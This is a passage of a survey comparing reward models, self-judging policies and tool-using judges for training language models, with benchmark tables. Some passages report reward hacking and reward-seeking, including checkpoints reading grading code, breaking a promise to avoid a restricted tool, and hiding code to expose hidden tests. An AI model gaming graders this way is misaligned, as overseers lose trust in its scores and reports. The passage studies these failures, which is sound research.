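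This judge has far more evidence than the ones in Grad2Reward and RLCE. It receives the commands each agent ran, their output, the test outcome, and a reference patch, which is a known correct fix that the policy doesn't have while it works. Wu and colleagues removed the agents' reasoning from the record and told the judge to ignore style and confidence, which makes it harder for an attempt to score well by sounding convincing. Because the judge needs a reference patch, the method as tested can't train on problems that nobody has solved.

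The table gives the average share of issues solved on two benchmarks built from real software projects.

| Policy and training steps | SWE-bench Verified: tests only | With self-ranking | SWE-bench-Live Lite: tests only | With self-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 | 31.0% | 33.2% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 | 32.1% | 34.7% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 | 34.4% | 35.5% | 7.7% | 8.6% |

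The gains are small, one to three points, but they appear in every comparison. Repeated evaluations of the same model on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.7 points, which does not include variation between training runs. Random rewards of the same size gave 30.9%, no better than tests alone, so the policy's rankings must have contained some useful information. Ranking the successful attempts as well gave no further improvement.

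Every ten training steps, Wu and colleagues had Kimi K2.5, a much stronger model, repeat 200 of the policy's comparisons. Agreement generally stayed around 0.6 to 0.7 in macro F1, which averages the F1 score over the possible verdicts. Guessing between two equally common verdicts would give about 0.5, so the policy agreed with Kimi only moderately. Agreement also fell somewhat late in training. Kimi's verdicts can be wrong, but the fall is consistent with training the policy to fix software slowly damaging its ability to judge. The tests kept any such damage from doing much harm.

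The experiment compares self-judgement with no extra judgement, so it does not show whether a separate reward model, given the same commands and reference patch, would have ranked the failures better.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, used self-judgement as a reward for only part of training. Before each action, their agent writes a short assessment of its progress, which counts as a reward of +0.1, 0 or −0.1. Training leaves out these rewards for the first 40 steps, phases them in by step 50, and removes them between steps 70 and 80 so that the final policy is optimised only for success in the environment. With Qwen3-4B, success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, was 86.7% with ordinary training, 91.4% when the agent wrote assessments that earned no reward, and 96.9% when the assessments earned rewards. On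 the shopping benchmark WebShop, the figures were 71.9%, 77.3% and 78.1%, so writing the assessments accounted for 5.4 of the 6.2 points gained.

The schedule matters because the formula lacks the cap used in behavioural self-rewarding. Success typically earns 1, but while the self-reward is at full strength, an agent that failed and praised itself on twenty steps would earn 2.

### When agreement is the whole reward

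A model can also judge its own answers by vote, with no judge reading them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem, treated the most common final answer as correct, and rewarded every solution that reached it. The reward used no answer key or other outside evidence.

For a while, this worked about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the true answers. On two of three training sets, it reached the same peak accuracy on separate competition problems. On the third and hardest, a set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy rose at a similar rate for the first 400 to 600 steps and reached about 75% of the level that training on the true answers eventually reached.

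Accuracy then collapsed, just as the self-assigned reward jumped and the policy moved sharply away from the original model. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. This behaviour earns the highest possible reward, since 32 identical answers always agree. The same thing happened on the easier MATH problems when training ran for more than two passes through the data.

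Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. One per cent of DAPO was enough.
- They took the majority answers from the original model before training and kept them fixed. This gave similar accuracy to the changing vote and stayed stable.
- They trained on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse. The size of the majority could identify these problems without an answer key.

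The second remedy suggests that much of the problem came from the judge changing during training, because a policy can't change labels that already exist, though it still learns any errors in them. Voting over more samples doesn't reliably help either. When Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on majority votes, its PrefEval score fell by 8 points with four samples per question and by 26 with sixteen. More samples give a better estimate of the model's most common answer, which was usually wrong on PrefEval.

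Freezing the judge does not remove the problem either. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed this for separate reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They let one large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-N, the large model's score followed

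$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each reward model. The score peaks at $d = a/2b$, and bigger reward models reached higher peaks.

Whether the reward comes from majority voting or a learned reward model, training helps at first but later makes the policy worse, and the reward does not show the decline. Majority voting can end worse because the policy can earn a perfect score without any knowledge of the question, whereas it can exploit a frozen reward model only where that model makes mistakes. With either reward, developers need a separate measurement to know when to stop training.

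### What a benchmark score predicts about training

RewardBench 2 scores correlate much better with best-of-N results than with results after training. Malik and colleagues found a best-of-N correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models, each choosing the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks.

One experiment used PPO to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. The untrained policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A version trained on the same preference data with direct preference optimisation, which uses no reward model, scored 60.3. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but among the reward models that suited the policy, all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 led to about the same result, close to 60.3.

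The reward models may be less alike than they look, for two reasons. First, Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint from each set of runs, which would hide a late decline like the one Gao and colleagues found. Second, accuracy ignores how far apart a reward model's scores are. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work by Razin and colleagues, who found that the spread of scores across a policy's answers also affects training. If a reward model ranks all the answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, PPO gets little training signal.

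The high-scoring reward models whose lineage made them train the policy badly had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy came from the Tulu line. Both descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base, so they shared their pretraining and differed only in later training. Sharing a base model was evidently not enough for a reward model to train the policy well. Results also dropped when a reward model had learned from prompts unlike those in the PPO run. Themis avoided this mismatch in its reinforcement learning test because the prompts came from its own dataset.

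This result favours reward models from the same model family as the policy, and a frozen copy of the policy is the closest possible judge. It doesn't settle the concern about shared errors, because an average over nine tasks can't show whether the policy's false beliefs survived training. The experiment also covered only reward models with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) as the policy, so it doesn't show what would happen with, for example, a Llama policy and a Qwen reward model.

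### Policies that follow the grader

All these failures start with a score that differs from what developers want. Training may also teach the policy to pursue the score itself, by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They use "grader" to cover a reward model in training, a scorer in an evaluation and a monitor in deployment.

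Reward-seeking is hard to observe, since a policy that does what its developers intend behaves in the same way whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards one way of writing code and users prefer the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

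$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}(\text{users prefer } f)$$

where each rate is how often that copy's code has feature $f$, for example a list comprehension instead of a loop. Setting the grader against another party is essential. If the documents covered only the grader, a model might infer that users like list comprehensions too, and write them for the users' sake.

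They applied this to several stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap tended to grow from early to late stages, though more strongly on some than on others. The gap between parties other than the grader, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

One further test involved honesty. The model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often it broke the promise:

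| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was the more honest of the two when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An evaluation that tended to produce this belief would have rated the late model as safer. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please one known party, and on short Python tasks the method identified the right party each time. The result still comes from one training run of a model that is no longer current, and the version OpenAI released also had safety training.

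The invented documents described an automatic grader for code. Nobody has run this comparison on policies trained by self-judges and by separate reward models, so the implications for each have to be inferred. A self-judge starts with the same knowledge as the policy, which may make its verdicts especially easy for the policy to anticipate. But a policy can learn to anticipate a separate judge too. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, a 4B model learned to predict GPT-5.4's scores more closely from only 160 examples. With a more accurate grader of either kind, the rewarded answer differs from the intended one less often, but the policy can still learn to follow the grader.

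Outside evidence has the same limit, and the policy may also try to exploit the tool that provides it. Højmark and colleagues report that the o3 checkpoints looked for or read the grading code in up to a third of samples on evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking. They also cite a test by the evaluation organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose a task's hidden tests. A grader that runs the policy's code needs to prevent that code from accessing its tests or verdict.

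## Combining learned preferences with tool checks

On many requests, a tool can measure only part of what matters, even if the policy cannot tamper with the grader. Suppose someone writes that their father died last night and asks for help with a message to their manager. A search can confirm how much bereavement leave the law allows, and a program can check that the message is under 100 words, but neither tool can check whether the message sounds cold or whether the writer would rather not mention the death.

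Harm also depends on context. The maximum safe dose of a painkiller is the same whether the person asking is a nurse or someone who has just described wanting to die, but the best answer is different. So it is unsurprising that code gave TIR-Judge no advantage on chat and safety. Tools still matter for such requests, because a kind answer is still bad if it gives the wrong dose. Designers therefore combine a source of preferences, such as human comparisons or a written standard, with a source of checks, and have to decide how much weight to give each.

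### Adding checks to a preference score

The simplest way to join them is addition. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, keep an ordinary scalar reward model and add the results of separate checks to its score:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $a_i$ is the result of check $i$, and $A_x$ is the set of checks that suit prompt $x$. Their system, RewardAgent, uses the reward model ArmoRM and sets $\lambda$ and every $w_i$ to 1.

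Suppose the reward model gives 0.6 to a warm answer with a false date and 0.4 to a plainer, correct one. If the fact check gives 0 to the first and 1 to the second, adding the scores with equal weights yields 0.6 and 1.4, and the correct answer wins. But if the reward model's scores usually differed by 3 points, the same check would almost never change the winner. A scalar reward has no natural scale, so equal weights do not ensure that preference and correctness affect the result equally.

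A language model, the router, chooses the checks. It reads the prompt along with a short handwritten description of each check and when to use it. RewardAgent has two:

- **Factuality.** A language model lists the points on which two answers disagree, writes queries about them, gathers evidence from Google or from its own memory, and gives each answer 0 or 1.
- **Instructions.** A language model picks out the constraints that a program can test, such as length or format, and writes a Python script for each. If a script crashes, the model reads the error and tries again. The score is the share of constraints met. Softer requirements, such as style, stay with the reward model.

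Checking only the claims on which two answers disagree takes far fewer searches than the evaluation agent's method of checking every claim, but it misses false claims that appear in both answers. Missing them does no harm when choosing between the two, but it leaves training without a signal to discourage the error.

### What the checks contributed

Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on RM-Bench's chat pairs, JudgeBench's knowledge pairs and IFBench, their own set of 444 pairs in which only one answer meets every constraint. With GPT-4o mini, RewardAgent averaged 72.5% over the three tests, compared with 56.5% for ArmoRM alone. To find the source of the gain, the researchers replaced each check with a direct score from the same language model.

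| Version (GPT-4o mini) | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 73.1% | 68.2% | 75.5% |
| Direct score instead of factuality check | 54.0% | 52.9% | 73.6% |
| Direct score instead of instruction check | 74.7% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Direct scores instead of both | 55.4% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| The suitable check chosen by hand | 76.7% | 70.1% | 77.5% |

The factuality check added 19 points on RM-Bench, but in these runs GPT-4o mini supplied the evidence from memory, without search. The gain must therefore come from the procedure, which has the model find where the two answers disagree and compare them on that point. Adding Google search lowered the overall score to 70.3% and the JudgeBench score from 68.2% to 60.7%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the search results contained irrelevant text. A tool did help in the instruction check, which runs code and raised accuracy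 on IFBench by 15 points.

Routing matters more when the language model is weak. RewardAgent with Llama 3 8B in place of GPT-4o mini scored 52.9% on JudgeBench when the model chose which checks to run, and 73.1% when the researchers applied the factuality check to every pair. The factuality check worked, but the small model often failed to call it.

Peng and colleagues then used the Llama version to build training data. Zephyr-7B, the policy, generated eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for direct preference optimisation.

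| Pairs chosen by | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval (instructions) | CELLO (complex instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| ArmoRM | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 58.1 |
| RewardAgent | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 65.7 |

Training on preferences alone lowered the policy's TriviaQA score by three points, and adding the tool checks prevented this drop. On MT-Bench, a test of general chat scored out of 10, the two trained policies scored 6.0 and 6.1, so adding the checks made little difference to general chat quality.

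The results were more mixed when the pairs came from UltraFeedback, which contains answers written by other models. RewardAgent's pairs again did better than ArmoRM's on TriviaQA, but slightly worse on TruthfulQA, CELLO and MT-Bench.

### Turning a written standard into a preference model

ArmoRM learned its preferences from labelled comparisons, and developers who change their minds about what they want have to collect such labels again. At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a language model's verdicts under a written standard:

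1. The policy writes two answers to a prompt designed to draw out something harmful.
2. A feedback model reads both answers and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. One principle asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.
3. The probabilities that the feedback model assigns to "A" and "B" become the label.
4. A separate preference model trains on 182,831 of these comparisons, along with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.
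5. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the preference model's scores.

The feedback model was usually a pretrained model from the same series as the policy, so this is self-evaluation in a loose sense. Its verdicts are then used to train a separate reward model, which stays fixed while the policy trains. The method uses no tools, and people still supply the preferences about helpfulness.

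Using probabilities as labels mattered because they determine how far apart the preference model learns to score two answers. If a label gives answer A a 60% chance of being better than answer B, the pairwise loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4. For a 99% label, the best difference is about 4.6. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it committed to one answer, so its labels were close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. Limiting the labels to between 40% and 60% fixed this, because the preference model still learned which answer was better but no longer learned such large differences in score.

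Crowdworkers rated the resulting policy as more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels, though Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly uneven. The evaluators had instructions to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question, whereas the people who produced the older labels had picked the less harmful answer, which was often the evasive one. The difference also illustrates Bai and colleagues' argument for written principles, since they could ask for less evasive answers by rewriting a sentence but could not easily update tens of thousands of old labels.

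The policy also learned to exploit the preference model. With too much training, it became harsh or added stock reassurance to most replies, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though this was an impression from reading samples.

A follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), compared preference models trained on different principles. A model trained to discourage a list of specific problem traits did significantly better on tests for those traits than the original constitutional preference models. A written standard therefore works best on the faults its writers thought of.

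### A critic that learns from checkable tasks

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in 2025. According to Kimi's announcement, the model acts as its own critic on tasks that no program can verify, such as writing a research report. It has no separate preference model for open-ended requests.

Before reinforcement learning, K2 learns from existing preference data how to judge answers. It then writes several answers to each open-ended prompt and compares them in pairs against rubrics. A tutorial from the cloud company DigitalOcean lists clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity among the rubrics' core values. Other rules forbid opening with praise for the user or justifying the answer's own quality. Moonshot wrote these rules to prevent reward hacking, since a judge may give higher marks to answers that contain flattery or claims about their own quality. Human annotators wrote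 further rubrics for particular kinds of request.

The critic keeps learning while the policy trains. Moonshot continuously updates it using K2's answers to maths, coding and other checkable prompts, along with their verified results. The idea is that a critic corrected on checkable tasks will also judge better on tasks with no answer key.

This is the weakest part of the design. Knowing which proof is right does not obviously help a model tell whether a condolence message is cold. Xu and colleagues found that judges trained only on reasoning data did poorly on chat, and that judges trained only on chat data did poorly on reasoning. K2's critic also learned from preference data, so that result does not rule out some transfer. Showing transfer would require comparing two critics, one trained with the updates and one without, against human ratings of open-ended answers. Besides self-judgement,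 Moonshot used a separately trained model to look for factual claims with no support in the context, and programs to check constraints such as length.

Similar designs appeared throughout 2026. *AudioRSI* (2026) trains a model that reasons about sound, and a copy of the policy compares its reasoning on $K$ attempts at the same question. The reward for attempt $k$ is

$$R_k = R_{\text{outcome},k} + \frac{\alpha}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} r(s_k, s_j)$$

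where $r(s_k, s_j)$ records whether attempt $k$ beats attempt $j$, and $\alpha$ is 1. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a wrong answer that wins every comparison scores as much as a right answer that loses every one. The cap in behavioural self-rewarding prevents this.

Some policies now write the grading rubrics as well as the answers. In *EvoRubric* (2026), one policy writes both, while the model that grades answers stays frozen. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the policy do research before it writes the rubrics, so outside evidence can shape the criteria. But a model graded against its own rubric can write a few trivial criteria and then meet them. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) addresses this by also rewarding answers that satisfy a reference rubric the model did not write.

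### Letting an agent find or write the scorer

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent run by GPT-5 to choose scoring tools, whereas RewardAgent's reward model and two checks were chosen in advance. The agent starts with a library containing one general reward model from the Skywork series. For each training prompt, it decides whether the library already contains a suitable scoring tool. If not, it either searches the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a specialised reward model and writes code to run it, or writes its own scoring script.

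The agent wrote 118 scripts, of which 112 ran. To count as running, a script only had to load, accept a made-up example and return a number, so this is weak evidence that the scores were right. The agent also retrieved 21 reward models, of which 10 were used. The others were too large, of the wrong type or too poorly documented.

Feng and colleagues trained two policies on a mix of maths, coding, translation and chat, and averaged the results over nine test sets:

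| Reward during training | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 37.8 | 29.1 | 32.0 | 71.7 |
| Skywork reward model (Llama) | 23.5 | 29.3 | 0.0 | 71.0 |
| Seed-X reward model (translation) | 17.3 | 35.1 | 0.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 45.9 | 92.0 | 78.3 |
| Rules and models chosen by hand | 33.6 | 44.4 | 95.3 | 74.6 |
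| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 | 93.7 | 74.8 |

The paper reports gains of 10.4% and 61.9%. These are relative to the untrained policies, and in points they are 3.9 and 18.0.

RLAR's large lead over the single reward models on Qwen3-8B comes mostly from GSM8K. The instructions for that test asked for four hash signs before the answer, but policies trained on a single scalar reward model put the answer in a box, the format another maths dataset required. They scored zero because of the format, although their scores on that other dataset rose. Without GSM8K, RLAR's lead over Seed-X shrinks from 12 points to about 2. Following a required format is still part of the task, and a short script can easily catch the mistake that the learned models missed. The single models were also unpredictable. Seed-X improved Qwen3-8B's scores on most tests but severely reduced Llama's maths and coding scores.

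On chat, where scripts help least, training with RLAR gave worse results than training with GPT-5 as the judge for both policies, and it left Llama slightly below its untrained score. GPT-5 also graded the chat test, which favours a policy trained on GPT-5's judgments. On Qwen3-8B, that policy's answers were nearly 50% longer than those of the policy trained with RLAR. RLAR's main advantage over the GPT-5 judge is efficiency, since a training run uses 24 million GPT-5 tokens instead of 120 million and takes a quarter of the GPU time.

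Although RLAR can write scripts, it sent 96.4% of scoring calls to learned reward models. That share is surprisingly high given that half the training prompts were maths or code, and it may come from a different mix of tasks. If it does apply to this run, the agent mostly chose between preference models. Feng and colleagues also note that the agent trusts the descriptions that model developers post online, so a developer could get a model chosen by exaggerating.

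### Testing a reward before using it

A script that runs can still read the wrong column of a spreadsheet. At Huawei, Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engine*, test each reward on deliberately chosen examples before an agent relies on it. Their tasks are open-ended office jobs, such as writing a weekly report from mixed files. If the report gives a completion rate of 92% but the source rows give 78%, a judge that reads only the report may approve it. The system builds its reward in five steps:

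1. Three language models draft what a good result needs before they see any attempt, then revise the list after reading a few.
2. Another component turns each requirement into a check, using code or a model's judgement. Firm requirements get a pass or a fail, while matters of quality get "fail", "partial" or "full". Each check returns its evidence, such as the expected and observed rates.
3. The system creates cases that should pass, cases that break one requirement, and near misses. Other language models label them without seeing the checks.
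4. When a check disagrees with a label, the system proposes a repair. It accepts the repair only if every case that already matched its label still does, at least one failure now matches, and no case is left undecided.
5. The reward is frozen. The agent uses it to revise its work and to help choose among attempts, and the reward can change only between rounds.

Under the rule in step 4, repairs never reduce agreement with the labels on the stored cases. But those labels also come from language models, so the rule preserves agreement with wrong labels as strictly as with correct ones.

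On Claw-Eval, a set of agent tasks with simulated services, the average score rose from 89.4 to 91.5, and the share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 78% to 84%. On 50 office tasks, the average rose from 81.1 to 82.2, which could be chance. The share of those tasks completed every time rose from 45% to 54%. Choosing with the reward beat choosing at random from the same attempts by 2.4 and 1.8 points, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gains. However, the system makes many more model calls than a single run, and the team did not test how well repeated sampling with an ordinary judge would do with the same computation.

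Counting ties as agreement, the frozen checks agreed with the benchmark grader's order on 81% of pairs on Claw-Eval and 82% on the office tasks. These figures are therefore more generous than pairwise accuracy. The results cover only revising and choosing finished work. Nobody has yet trained a policy on these rewards, and Feng and colleagues accept that a policy could still exploit a frozen reward.

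### Who should judge questions of value

The best argument for a separate learned model is that it learns directly from human preferences. People can choose the warmer of two messages without explaining why, and the model can learn from that choice. Once trained, the model scores an answer in one pass, and the same answer gets the same score throughout the language model's training.

However, the labels also reflect the labellers' habits and the instructions they had at the time, as the evasive answers from Anthropic's models showed. A fixed score also becomes less useful as the policy changes. *RARE* (2026), which works with rubrics, points out that fixed criteria can stop distinguishing between a policy's answers. A frozen preference model can have the same problem, in addition to the over-optimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured.

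Self-evaluation can follow a written standard that anyone can read and revise, and the judge may improve along with the policy. But the standard leaves much unspecified. A principle about what a wise person would say depends on the model's idea of wisdom, which it learned from human text and preference data. People therefore still influence the evaluation, but at an earlier stage. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes methods that draw their rubrics from expert answers or combine human criteria with a model's own.

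The second point is uncertain. In the software experiment by Wu and colleagues, the policy's agreement with a stronger judge fell late in training even though it solved more issues. Kimi K2's updates might prevent such a decline on checkable tasks, but they give no direct evidence about kindness or harm.

Constitutional AI suggests that developers can combine a written standard they can edit with a fixed preference model that scores answers using little compute. But each time they edit the standard, they have to generate new comparisons and retrain the preference model. To find out whether a live self-critic is worth the extra compute, researchers would have to train one policy with the self-critic and another with the preference model, using the same written standard and tool checks, and ask people to compare the answers.

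## Tool-using judges and reward models on the same benchmarks

In most of these papers, researchers tested their own judge on data they had chosen, so it is hard to tell whether one design is better than another. In November 2026, You and colleagues compared eight judges on the same three benchmarks. They copied scores from earlier papers where these existed and ran public code to get the rest.

The survey calls five of the eight judges agentic, meaning the judge runs at least one separate check, with or without a tool, and uses the result in its verdict. Multi-Agent Verification has several language-model verifiers each approve or reject a different aspect of an answer, then adds up the approvals. VerifiAgent first checks whether a solution is complete and consistent, then chooses a tool to test it. The other three agentic judges are TIR-Judge, Themis and RewardAgent, which adds tool checks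 to a preference score. The last three judges in the table reason in text alone.

| Judge | Base model | Tools | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Qwen3-8B | Code | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| RewardAgent | ArmoRM 8B plus two small language models | Code, optional search | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Qwen3-8B | None | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
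| VerifiAgent | Qwen3-8B | Code, search, solvers | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Vicuna-7B | Seven | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM | 7B model | None | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM | 7B model | None | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | 7B model | None | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

In these figures, RM-R1 narrowly beats TIR-Judge on JudgeBench, and You et al. conclude that strong text-only models match or slightly surpass the best agentic judge on that benchmark. But TIR-Judge's JudgeBench score of 66.7 is probably a copying error. Its other two scores belong to the 8B Zero version, which compares answers in pairs. The 66.7 and the four subject scores behind it match the row in Xu et al. for a distilled 4B version, which scores one answer at a time. The 8B version scored 72.0, about four points more than RM-R1.

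RewardAgent's overall RewardBench score of 87.6 seems to give more weight to the larger of the benchmark's four parts. The totals in the other rows are plain averages of the parts, and RewardAgent's plain average is 85.1.

With both corrections, TIR-Judge scores highest on all three benchmarks. The other four agentic judges score below the best text-only judge on every benchmark, and below all three text-only judges on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

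### Base model, age and training

The table does not compare like with like, because the judges differ in base model, training and date as well as in their use of tools. Xu and colleagues' results help separate these, since they include the same models with and without code:

| Judge | Code | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained as a judge | No | 87.0 | 77.9 | 67.5 |
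| Qwen3-8B, untrained as a judge | Yes | 86.2 | 77.3 | 65.9 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | Yes | 89.1 | 83.7 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 93.4 | 81.9 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 90.1 | 80.9 | 74.6 |
| RRM-32B | No | 91.2 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| RM-R1 32B | No | 90.9 | 83.9 | 78.4 |

Qwen3-8B, with no tools and no training as a judge, beats the three trained text-only 7B judges on RewardBench and RM-Bench and roughly ties with the best of them on JudgeBench, so TIR-Judge started with an advantage. Training with code added between two and six points. Giving code to an untrained model slightly lowered every score in the table, so the tool alone does not explain TIR-Judge's lead. The two 32B text-only judges beat TIR-Judge on all three benchmarks, though RM-R1 leads by only 0.2 points on RM-Bench.

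Multi-Agent Verification and VerifiAgent also use Qwen3-8B, but they score more than 20 points below the plain model on JudgeBench. Their procedures evidently lost information that the model could use when it read both answers directly. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a judge that adds up approvals often gives two answers the same total, and counting ties as errors can push accuracy below 50%.

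RewardAgent's scores depend heavily on the language models that run its checks. You et al. used Llama 3 8B and a 7B coding model. When Xu et al. used Qwen3 instead, the score rose from 51.9 to 59.4 on JudgeBench and from 64.9 to 69.7 on RM-Bench. ArmoRM, the scalar reward model inside RewardAgent, scores 67.7 on RM-Bench by itself, so on that benchmark the checks helped a little with the stronger model and hurt with the weaker ones.

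Themis has by far the oldest base model, Vicuna-7B from 2023, while many of the answers in JudgeBench come from GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Its training data also included weather reports and translations to check, which these benchmarks rarely call for. Themis averaged 52.0 on RewardBench, but it scored 82.7% on easy chat and only 37.1% on reasoning. The reasoning score is so far below 50% that Themis must have followed some cue that pointed to the worse answer in most of those pairs. Its low scores are weak evidence against tool-using reward models in general, because nobody has retrained Themis's design on a current base model and compared it with a text-only version.

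The amount of training data does not explain the ranking. RRM-7B was trained on about 420,000 examples, RM-R1 on 73,000, TIR-Judge on 26,000 and Think-RM on 10,000. The content of the examples may matter more, but the survey's comparison cannot isolate its effect.

### When the answer contains all the evidence

A tool can improve a verdict only if it supplies something the judge could not get by reading, and for many benchmark pairs it can add little. If one solution to a maths problem drops a minus sign, the text contains everything needed to find the error, and a capable model can often judge the pair correctly by reading carefully.

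RewardBench also leaves little room for improvement; *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes its scores as close to saturation. You et al. point out that none of the three benchmarks separates the effect of gathering evidence from that of reasoning or of knowing when to stop. A judge that guesses correctly gets the same credit as one that runs a useful test.

A judge needs more than the text when the text is only a claim about something else. For example, if an agent reports that it moved every duplicate file into a new folder, the judge has to look in the folder.

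### AJ-Bench: judging with access to the environment

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on cases like this. It has 155 tasks and 516 records of agents attempting them, in web search, data systems and office software. For data systems and office software, the researchers replay the agent's recorded actions to restore the files, database or desktop to the state the agent left them in. The judge can then open files, run queries or inspect the screen before deciding whether the attempt succeeded. For web search, the judge can visit pages. One task asks for films released on the same day in China and the United States, and the judge opens the box-office pages that the answer cites to compare the dates.

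People wrote or checked most of the labels, with help from verification scripts on the data tasks. Six language models voted on the labels for the small broad-search part.

The score is F1, which here combines precision $P$, the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, with recall $R$, the share of successful attempts that the judge accepted:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 favors lenient judges. If half of the attempts succeeded, a judge that accepted all of them would have 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 67. The third column below gives this accept-all baseline for each part, calculated from the error rates that Shi and colleagues report.

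| Part | Records | Accepting everything | GPT-5 mini, no access | GPT-5 mini, access | DeepSeek-V3.2, no access | DeepSeek-V3.2, access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 27 | 64 | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep web search | 156 | 80 | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| File systems | 129 | 62 | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 100 | 64 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Presentations | 42 | 67 | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
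| Word documents | 24 | 67 | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 38 | 67 | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average | | 67 | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Access raised the average score by about 13 points for both models. Without access, only four of the 13 judges that Shi and colleagues tested scored higher than a judge that accepts everything. The best of them, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1, higher than GPT-5 mini with access but lower than DeepSeek-V3.2 with access.

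Since F1 favours leniency, some of the gain could come from judges accepting more. A fairer measure averages the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so accepting everything scores 50%. On that measure, access still raised GPT-5 mini from 61% to 73% and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 65% to 75%, so the benefit is not just leniency. On the web-search parts, which are the closest to judging an ordinary answer, the gain ranges from six to nine points.

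The error rates are also a problem for anyone who wants to use such a judge as a reward, because a policy trained on its verdicts would often be rewarded for tasks it had not completed. With access to the file system, DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected 9% of successful attempts instead of 30%, but it still accepted 49% of the failed ones, almost the same as without access. On databases it accepted 57% of the failed attempts.

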